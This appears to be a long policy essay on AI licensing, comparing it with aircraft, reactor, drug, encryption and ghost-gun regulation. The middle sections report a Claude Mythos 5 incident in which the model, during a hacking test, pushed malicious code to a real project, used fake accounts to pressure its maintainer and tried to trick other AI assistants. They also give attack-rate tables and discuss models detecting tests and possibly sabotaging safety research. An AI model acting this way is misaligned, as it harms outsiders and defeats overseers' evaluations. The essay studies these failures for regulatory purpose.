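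The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a performance standard for saws in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The standard would have required a saw to limit the cut in a test probe to 3.5 millimetres. Makers objected that the cheapest saws would more than double in price and that SawStop would control the market through its patents. SawStop promised in 2024 to let anyone use a key patent if the rule took effect. The commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, more than 20 years after SawStop's inventor first petitioned for a rule.

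The United States is again trying something like the 1974 interlock. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. Unlike the devices for convicted drivers, it would have to work passively, without the driver having to blow into a tube. IIHS has estimated that such systems could eventually save more than 9,000 lives a year.

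NHTSA was supposed to issue the standard by November 2024. It asked for comments in January 2024 but missed the deadline, and had still not proposed a standard in early 2026. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", but the House of Representatives voted in January 2026 against cutting off its funding.

Accuracy is a serious obstacle. If Americans make 500 million car journeys a day and the system wrongly stops a sober driver on one journey in 10,000, it would strand 50,000 people every day, some of them on the way to a hospital. A court can much more easily justify imposing a few false alarms on a convicted drunk driver.

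### Which AI safeguards resemble a boiler test?

The successful devices dealt with failures that engineers understood. Inspectors or crash laboratories could test the devices, and someone counted the accidents that still happened. The devices also caused little inconvenience to the people who had to live with them. The saw brake met most of these conditions and still failed politically, so meeting them does not guarantee success. But a legislator should hesitate before requiring a device that does not meet them.

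Among AI safeguards, rules for isolating models during tests are the most similar to the boiler test. The break-in at Hugging Face showed which failure to guard against. Before a test began, an inspector could check the network connections and try to send a message out. The burden would fall on a few developers, and their customers would hardly notice it. The comparison is imperfect because a capable model might find a way out that the inspector missed.

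Misuse filters meet the conditions less well. Developers know some of the requests they want to block and can test for those, but attackers look for wording that the test left out. Boiler inspectors don't face this problem, because a boiler's weak points don't change in response to the inspection. Filters also burden honest users such as security testers.

Emergency shutdown controls are easier to test, since a company can hold a drill. They also burden users very little until someone triggers a shutdown. But a drill can't show whether the controls would work against a model that acted to avoid shutdown.

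All these safeguards work best when the operator cannot easily remove them. Someone who downloads a model can remove its filter, and a skilled 3D printer owner might similarly remove the software that some legislators want printers to include to block gun parts.

Developers could also offset their own safeguards. A company with a good filter may feel able to release a more capable model, just as a driver with good brakes may follow the next car more closely. If a filter stops 90% of successful misuse, the break-even formula gives 0.9 / 0.1, so the benefit would disappear if the new model made the remaining misuse 900% more harmful, or ten times as harmful. A tenfold increase is hard to imagine for driving, but much easier to imagine for software whose hacking ability can improve dramatically in one generation.

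Governments can't yet tell whether this is happening, because they have no reliable count of AI accidents. NHTSA has kept a national record of fatal crashes since 1975, which lets it check whether a safety device works after millions of people have bought it. Steamboat regulators had nothing as good, and historians were still correcting their figures in the 1990s. A law requiring AI safeguards would need a similar record of incidents from its first day, including near misses and attacks that a filter stopped.

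## Can an examiner tell whether a product is safe? Aircraft, reactors and AI models

A steamboat inspector could put a boiler under pressure and see whether it leaked. Nobody can examine an airliner, a reactor or an AI model so directly, because the failures that matter most are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

Under a statistical rule of thumb, if a machine runs for *n* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3/*n* times an hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects failures that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that from flight records alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for a thousand years.

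Examiners therefore approve an argument about how a product could fail and use tests to check the argument's premises, so a licence is only as reliable as that argument.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

An American airliner goes through roughly these steps:

1. The FAA and the maker settle the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. If the design has a feature that the rules did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
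2. The maker plans how it will show compliance with each rule, by calculation, simulation, ground test or flight.
3. It carries out the plan. Engineers load a wing to 150% of the greatest force they expect in service. Volunteers leave a full cabin within 90 seconds, using half the exits.
4. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
5. The factory gets a production certificate once it shows that it can build accurate copies, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.
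6. An FAA board decides what training pilots need for the new type.
7. Makers and airlines report failures in service. The FAA can order inspections or repairs, or ground the whole fleet.

In the third step, engineers reach the figure of one in a billion by combining failure rates they can measure. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This works only if the parts are independent and the engineers have correctly judged how bad each failure would be. On the 737 MAX, Boeing misjudged how bad one failure would be, so it saw no need for a backup.

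### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. At first MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and also needed a signal from an accelerometer. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far and removed the need for the accelerometer signal. A single faulty sensor could then trigger it repeatedly.

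Boeing rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

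The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees check compliance on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to check everything itself. By late 2016 it had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. The FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not know how much MCAS had changed, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled those staff. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA had never examined MCAS as a complete system, partly because it received the information in fragments.

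The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots and estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more such crashes could happen over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States two days after that.

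The MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. A law passed in December 2020 requires makers to disclose safety-critical information. It also requires the FAA to approve each of the makers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical feature, it must check the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react.

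Approving the MAX's design properly would still not have made every aircraft safe. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The panel's design was sound, but workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts.

Delegation can work. American airlines used delegated certification for decades and went almost 16 years, until January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the MAX shows how a change that looks minor can invalidate an earlier review, and AI developers change their models constantly. OpenAI wants thresholds for when a new version needs another government evaluation. If the developer decides which changes meet them, it will be in much the same position as Boeing was with MCAS.

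### Licensing a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally licenses a reactor in two stages. A company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis of the design and the site. It then applies for an operating licence, submitting a final analysis of the finished plant. A newer route combines the two permissions and lets the company use a design that the NRC has already certified.

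The analysis must show that the plant would survive a set of imagined emergencies called design-basis accidents. In one of them, a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. The company must assume that another important piece of equipment fails at the same time and still show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents could happen. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators then fail one time in 200, and the remaining cooling fails one time in 25. That sequence would damage the core once in 100,000 years, since 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.04 is 0.00001. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can identify. The NRC's benchmark for the total is one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation.

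Both methods depend on which failures the analysts think of. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the accident happened when a small valve stuck open and confused operators cut back the emergency cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded generators that were supposed to back each other up. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that the height of the seawall and the position of the generators were decided before construction began.

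Actual accidents give a rough check on the calculations. Five reactors suffered severe core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the NRC's benchmark, although only one of the five had an NRC licence.

Reactor operators need licences too. They pass a written examination and a simulator test, and keep taking tests for as long as they work there. Verma and Williams attribute the safety of today's reactors to decades of trial and error, trained operators, models of how equipment fails, and heavy oversight. A new technology has not had time to acquire most of these.

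The United States is now trying to license reactors faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. Another order let the Department of Energy authorise some test reactors itself. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety requirements for these reactors without telling the public. In March 2026 the NRC permitted TerraPower to build a reactor in Wyoming cooled by sodium instead of water, about two years after the company applied. So examiners can deal with an unfamiliar design fairly quickly, though speed is not evidence that they reviewed it carefully.

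If the NRC misses its deadline, it loses some of its fees, but the reactor still needs a licence. Under OpenAI's plan, if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the plan suggests a time-limited extension instead, so that a delay at a busy agency would not automatically allow the release of an unexamined model.

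Many researchers doubt that nuclear rules offer many lessons for AI, which is general-purpose and hard to detect. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons and found that the comparison can be useful even when the policies would not transfer, because it can show why a method would fail. The important difference for licensing is that engineers can measure how often a reactor's backup generator fails to start, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates that an examiner could multiply together.

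### What drug-style approval needs

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. Nobody can calculate a new drug's safety from its chemistry, so regulators rely on experiments. A company usually tests a drug on a small group of people, then on patients, then in large trials that randomly assign patients to the drug or to an alternative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results before allowing sales.

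Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who has written extensively about the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered whether this would work for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a requirement for a minimum amount of experiment, combined with a licence that depends on the results. They found four places where frontier AI fits it badly:

- **The product:** A pill has a fixed composition. A developer can change a model's safeguards, connect it to new tools or retrain it, and it is unclear at what point it becomes a different product.
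- **The harm:** A trial measures known outcomes, such as deaths from heart attacks. With AI, regulators may not know which harms to look for, let alone their probability.
- **The spread:** A drug's side effects mostly stay with the patient. Harm from an AI model can spread to people who never used it.
- **The responsibility:** One company usually sponsors a drug. An AI product may combine one firm's model, another's software and a customer's data.

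The closest equivalent to a drug trial for AI is an experiment like that of Hong and colleagues, who compared novices doing laboratory work with and without AI models. Its results were fairly clear for one kind of user and one kind of harm. But unlike a drug, which stays the same for decades after passing its trial, the models were out of date by the time the results appeared.

Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, and thought that better testing and experience with milder forms of AI regulation might overcome some of these problems. Tests of AI models' hacking ability are much better now than when they wrote. But an AI model, unlike a drug, might behave differently when a regulator is watching.

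### A safety case for a model

A safety case, the kind of written argument Smith proposes for automated vehicles, can be made without a standard test. The developer states a claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a developer could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model could do harm but can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

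The first argument is the easiest to test, but it is much harder to make about hacking now that the two OpenAI models have broken into every simulated company network. The second is about things an engineer can inspect, such as network connections and monitoring. The third depends on how a model behaves when it has a real opportunity to do harm, which examiners usually have to simulate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. One of its main claims is that severe hidden misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, is very unlikely in Anthropic's models. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of its actual training, and behavioural tests. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

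Several lines of evidence can be much stronger than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checks would miss a hidden problem 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three would miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, of cases. If all three rely on the model behaving the same way whether or not it is watched, they could fail together, as some of Fukushima's backup generators did when the tsunami flooded them. The chance that all three miss the problem could then be close to 30%.

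Anthropic also expresses most of its conclusions in words like "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which an examiner cannot combine the way a reactor analyst combines probabilities. The August report raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains that recent incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain. What evidence should move the estimate to the next level is hard to say. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research had stopped distinguishing between strong models, and that the company had overlooked a gap in its misuse filters for eleven months. A safety case for those filters could have looked convincing throughout that time.

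### When a model recognises the test

In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the testers had left internet access on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. No real harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

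Mythos 5 had often stated in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it from attacking. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise to the summary of earlier work that the model was using, then let it continue in a simulation. It attacked every time. When they asked it directly, it usually said an attack would hurt a real person. Even with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

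An examiner who only interviewed the model would therefore have got the wrong answer. A written exam is more reliable for human drivers, though still limited, because a learner who can explain why a red light matters will usually stop at one.

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

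| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
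| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A regulator could easily misread this as a list of safe and unsafe models. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might behave worse where attacking was easier. OpenAI's next two models attacked more often.

The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but their outputs also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5's outputs did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at detecting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

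An examiner can also make the opposite mistake and judge a model more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise examiners to treat such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also called its target simulated when the target was a real person.

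Anthropic has tried to look inside its models for signs of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5, the model internally treated the situation as a test in a way that affected something it did. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator cannot correct the test results for test awareness.

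More realistic tests would help, but they probably wouldn't solve the problem completely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. In its account of this work, UK AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it was confident of success, and that the institute's method might not catch this.

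### Where is the line for biology?

Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon looks simpler than testing its intentions. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

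In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. It had given expert teams 16 hours to work with the model on research projects, one of them on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In the virus exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

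Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but disputes the method. He asks what number would have crossed the threshold, since Anthropic gives none, and doubts that this kind of exercise would catch a sudden advance before it happened. A rise from 8.4 days to 15 is large, yet the company could describe it as another increase that stays below the threshold, and could say the same about the next one.

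Anthropic also changed its definition of the novel-weapons threshold in the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objected that the new wording covers only whether a model replaces scarce experts and omits other ways it might help to produce a weapon. The change might well make the definition clearer. But an aircraft maker cannot rewrite the certification basis after seeing its test results, and a regulator that adopted company thresholds would need a similar rule.

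A badly defined threshold can still be useful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's earlier thresholds with pushing it to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company could tell that better filters were worth having without knowing exactly how dangerous a model was.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the idea of licensed private verifiers, thinks the lack of good tests is a reason to license the testers. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), she supports the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under the bill, licensed private organisations would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report at least twice a year to CAISI,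 the government's AI testing centre. If one found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

This differs from Ball's private regulators in two ways. Developers of the most powerful models could not opt out, and the government would decide how much risk was acceptable, while the verifiers would only work out how to measure it.

Hadfield accepts that nobody can yet say when a tester has done enough to call a model safe. She argues that a guaranteed market would attract money and talent to the problem, which a few small organisations such as METR now work on with whatever access they can negotiate. A government agency running its own tests would have to start with today's inadequate methods and might keep using them after better ones appeared.

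The Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a similar system of certified assessors in OpenAI's plan objects that there is no pool of qualified assessors to license, and that developers would choose and pay them. It argues that private assessors make sense when a government has too many products to examine, but that there are only about five frontier developers, so officials could do the work themselves, with easier access to the classified information that some tests need. It also argues that whoever designs the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous, even if the law defines it differently.

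The 737 MAX case supports the worry about payment, because Boeing's own employees were checking its work. Independent firms should face less pressure, but a firm with only five possible customers has a strong reason not to lose one. The government could assign verifiers at random, as Anthropic has suggested for evaluators, and pay them from a fee on developers.

Government testing also has problems. According to the critique, the House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and the expensive part would be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay far more. UK AISI's work suggests that a public body can recruit good testers and publish unwelcome results, but UK AISI also let a model attack a stranger. With so few developers, it seems better to start with a public examiner that hires private specialists for particular tests than to wait for an industry of verifiers to form.

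### What follows if the tests are not good enough?

Some people conclude that a licence would be meaningless, because officials would be certifying safety without being able to measure it, and the public would trust the certificate. Prohibitionists agree that the tests are inadequate, but conclude that nobody should get approval until they improve.

The share of approved models that are dangerous depends heavily on how many dangerous models the test catches. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models submitted are dangerous, and that a test passes every safe model but catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Then 900 safe models and 10 dangerous ones pass, so about 1% of approved models are dangerous. Now suppose that most dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so it catches only 10% of them. Then 90 dangerous models pass along with the 900 safe ones, and about 9% of approved models are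 dangerous, compared with 10% of those submitted.

A 9% chance of a fatal defect would be unacceptable in an airliner, but a 9% chance of failure would be no reason to delay a model whose worst failure is a bad meeting summary. The prohibitionists' inference is therefore strong for systems that could cause irreversible harm and weak for everything else. Prohibition would also limit what researchers can learn about failures, because they learn partly from models in use.

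A licence would still have some value, because a failed test proves much more than a passed one. Mythos 5's 60% attack rate is good evidence of a problem, and an agency with the power to refuse a licence could have acted on it, for instance by forbidding anyone to run Mythos 5 on hacking tasks with open internet access. Opus 5.5's rate of zero is poor evidence of safety, so the agency would have to say plainly that its approval meant only that it had found no reason to refuse.

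If testers cannot establish that a capable model is trustworthy, an examiner can instead ask the developer to show that its controls would hold even if the model misbehaved. An engineer can test those controls by attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise call for test environments that would contain a model even if it tried to escape. But the developer's argument holds only while the model stays on computers that the developer controls.

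## Can a licence reach what can be copied? Encryption, home-made guns and AI models

Nuclear reactors are scarce, easy to see and very hard to build, so a government that licenses them can be fairly sure it knows where they all are. Frontier AI models are also hard to build, since training one takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, but anyone with a hard drive can copy the finished model. The United States has already tried to license encryption, which people could also copy, and is now struggling to regulate guns that people can make at home.

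### Export licences for encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) explains that Americans could make and use strong encryption within the United States but could not freely export it. For decades the government treated it as a munition, like a fighter aircraft.

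*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that an exporter had to name the product and the final customer, then wait weeks or months for a licence. This suited a company that sold a few cipher machines to foreign governments, but not one that sold software through resellers and never learned who bought it. Officials could also refuse a licence without considering whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

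Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented the form of encryption that protects internet commerce, was a leading opponent of the controls, but he and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and making a separate strong version for Americans was expensive, so many sold everyone the weak one. A 1992 deal gave quick approval to certain products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken 2^16 times as long, or more than 5,000 years.

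The controls broke down in the 1990s, when ordinary businesses came to need encryption and ordinary programmers could write it. Philip Zimmermann's email program PGP, which used keys far longer than the rules allowed, reached foreign users through the internet. Prosecutors investigated, then dropped the case. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk of the same code. It also reports that an appeals court held that such code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or selling encryption products that were, on average, about as good as American ones.

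The government gave up most of the controls that September. Under the new rules, a company submitted a retail product for a single review and could ship it after 30 days if it heard nothing. OpenAI's proposal for testing AI models has a similar deadline, though the encryption deadline was part of a retreat from licensing.

### The Clipper chip

While it was still restricting exports, the government also tried to build police access into encryption at home. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls:

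1. Each chip had its own key and used a strong secret algorithm.
2. The government kept a copy of the key in two halves, one at the Treasury and one at a Commerce Department agency.
3. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that would let police with legal authority obtain both halves and unlock the conversation.
4. The receiving chip refused to work unless this block looked valid.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the last step. The receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A computer could try random blocks until one passed, which would give the callers strong encryption that the police could not unlock.

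Hardly anybody had wanted the chip even before Blaze's discovery. Only two of the 320 public comments on it were favourable, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held. Kehl and colleagues, whose institute supports strong encryption, call the discovery the "final death blow", but officials then spent several years promoting software versions. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the policy finally failed because industry warned that it would hold back American technology companies abroad. This seems more convincing, because engineers could have repaired the flaw Blaze found, but foreign customers would still not have wanted a product that the US government could unlock.

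The chip was voluntary, and anyone who disliked it could use other encryption. A compulsory misuse filter on AI models would have the same weakness if people could easily get a similar model without one.

### Guns from a kit or a printer

A "ghost gun" is a privately made gun without a serial number. Companies used to sell kits with a nearly finished frame, the part that American law treats as the gun itself, and buyers could complete it at home without a background check. In 2017 police reported to federal authorities that they had recovered roughly 1,600 privately made guns in crimes. By 2023 the yearly figure was close to 27,500, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, and the figures do not show how many of the guns were 3D-printed.

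In 2022 the ATF, the federal firearms agency, began treating easily completed gun kits as guns, so sellers needed a licence and had to add serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). By then, recoveries of home-made guns had levelled off or fallen in New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore, according to court documents cited in KAAL-TV's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*. Four cities are not much evidence, but they suggest licensing can still help when a home-made product depends on a part that somebody sells.

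In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that key sections of the rule were unconstitutional, partly because they did not make clear when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a gun. The order protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally…* (2026). The Supreme Court had earlier decided that Congress authorised the rule, but it did not consider these constitutional objections.

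Someone with a 3D printer can make a gun from a design file, without a kit, so two states have passed laws to regulate the printers. Software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and block close matches. New York's governor signed its law on 27 May 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*) as part of the state budget, and California's became law on 26 September. As of December 2026, neither law yet imposes any requirements on printers.

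The New York law (Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*) gives a group of experts a year to recommend standards, and then gives the state nine months to write rules. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write rules until they decide that it is. Syracuse Law Review's *Blueprint Blocking* gives 2029 as the target for the software.

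California's requirement that 3D printers block firearm printing depends on ASTM International, a private standards body. From July 2027, the state's justice department must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for the blocking software. If it has, the department gets up to two years to issue guidance or regulations. If there is still no standard in July 2029, the department can stop checking, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). ASTM could therefore prevent the requirement from ever taking effect by not writing a standard. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, adds that existing printers are exempt.

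Even a finished standard might achieve little. A company that sells shape-matching software told ABC News that the technology was ready, but Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing and supports the laws, says "it's not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere. A stricter filter would catch more altered designs but also block more harmless objects that resemble gun parts.

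### Why AI laws count operations

Legislators who wanted to regulate AI looked for something they could count, like a gun kit, and chose the computation used in training. For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance as roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, therefore needed about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A training run of that size also needs many chips in a data centre, which is difficult to hide. When governments chose their thresholds, models trained with more computation were usually more capable.

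The 10^26 threshold was always a rough guess. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, and California legislators used it in SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had shown that catastrophic risk begins at 10^26. Supporters of the bill wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

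OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in the month of the veto. Such models perform better when given more computing time in use, which a training threshold does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

Counting training computation has also become harder. Developers often restart a failed training run from an earlier point, so a law has to specify whether to count the lost work. It also has to specify whether to count the computation one model uses to write training data for another. If models start learning continuously from their users, it may become unclear when training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer all these questions, but expect different states to answer them differently and companies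 to exploit the differences.

### What a line at 10^26 would catch

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If training a model to a given level of ability takes *C* operations today, it should take *C*/6^*t* after *t* years. A level that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The number needed would fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months.

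Better algorithms let developers train capable models using less computing power than a fixed threshold, and cheaper chips push more ordinary models over it. SB 1047's sponsors added a minimum training cost of $100 million to exclude the ordinary models, but that also left more of the capable ones uncovered.

The first problem has already occurred. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high, so outsiders could not reliably have told which models exceeded 10^26.

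A licence that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's releases this year, while covering a mediocre model from a less efficient rival. California's disclosure law reaches somewhat further, because a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework. But it requires reports only for new models above the threshold. Kaplan's statement concerns one company and supports the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers, but it is consistent with the trend that Ho and colleagues measured.

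Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep pace with sixfold gains, but it would fall from 10^26 to below 3 × 10^24 within two years, and they would soon be regulating many small developers with no dangerous models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to look at a company's total use instead of the amount used for each model.

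### Choosing a different trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base legal duties on a company's annual spending on AI research or computing. They expect this approach to cover about five to ten AI developers in the United States. A regulator could also examine risks that do not come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

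| Trigger | Known before training? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Roughly | Efficient models, and models that improve with more computing time in use |
| Company's spending | Yes | Small companies that catch up cheaply |
| Company's revenue | Yes | Well-funded start-ups with nothing on sale yet |
| Tested capability | No | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

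A law that applies only above a set level of spending can keep covering the leading AI companies, since they will probably keep spending heavily however efficient training becomes. It does much less about imitators, because as costs fall, companies too small to be covered can soon train similar models.

Tested capability is closest to what regulators care about, but it can be measured only after a model is built, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that one purpose of regulation is to find out which capabilities are dangerous, so lawmakers cannot wait until everyone agrees on a list. The most sensible arrangement is probably to use spending to decide which companies must test and report, and the test results to decide which of their models need permission.

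### After the weights are public

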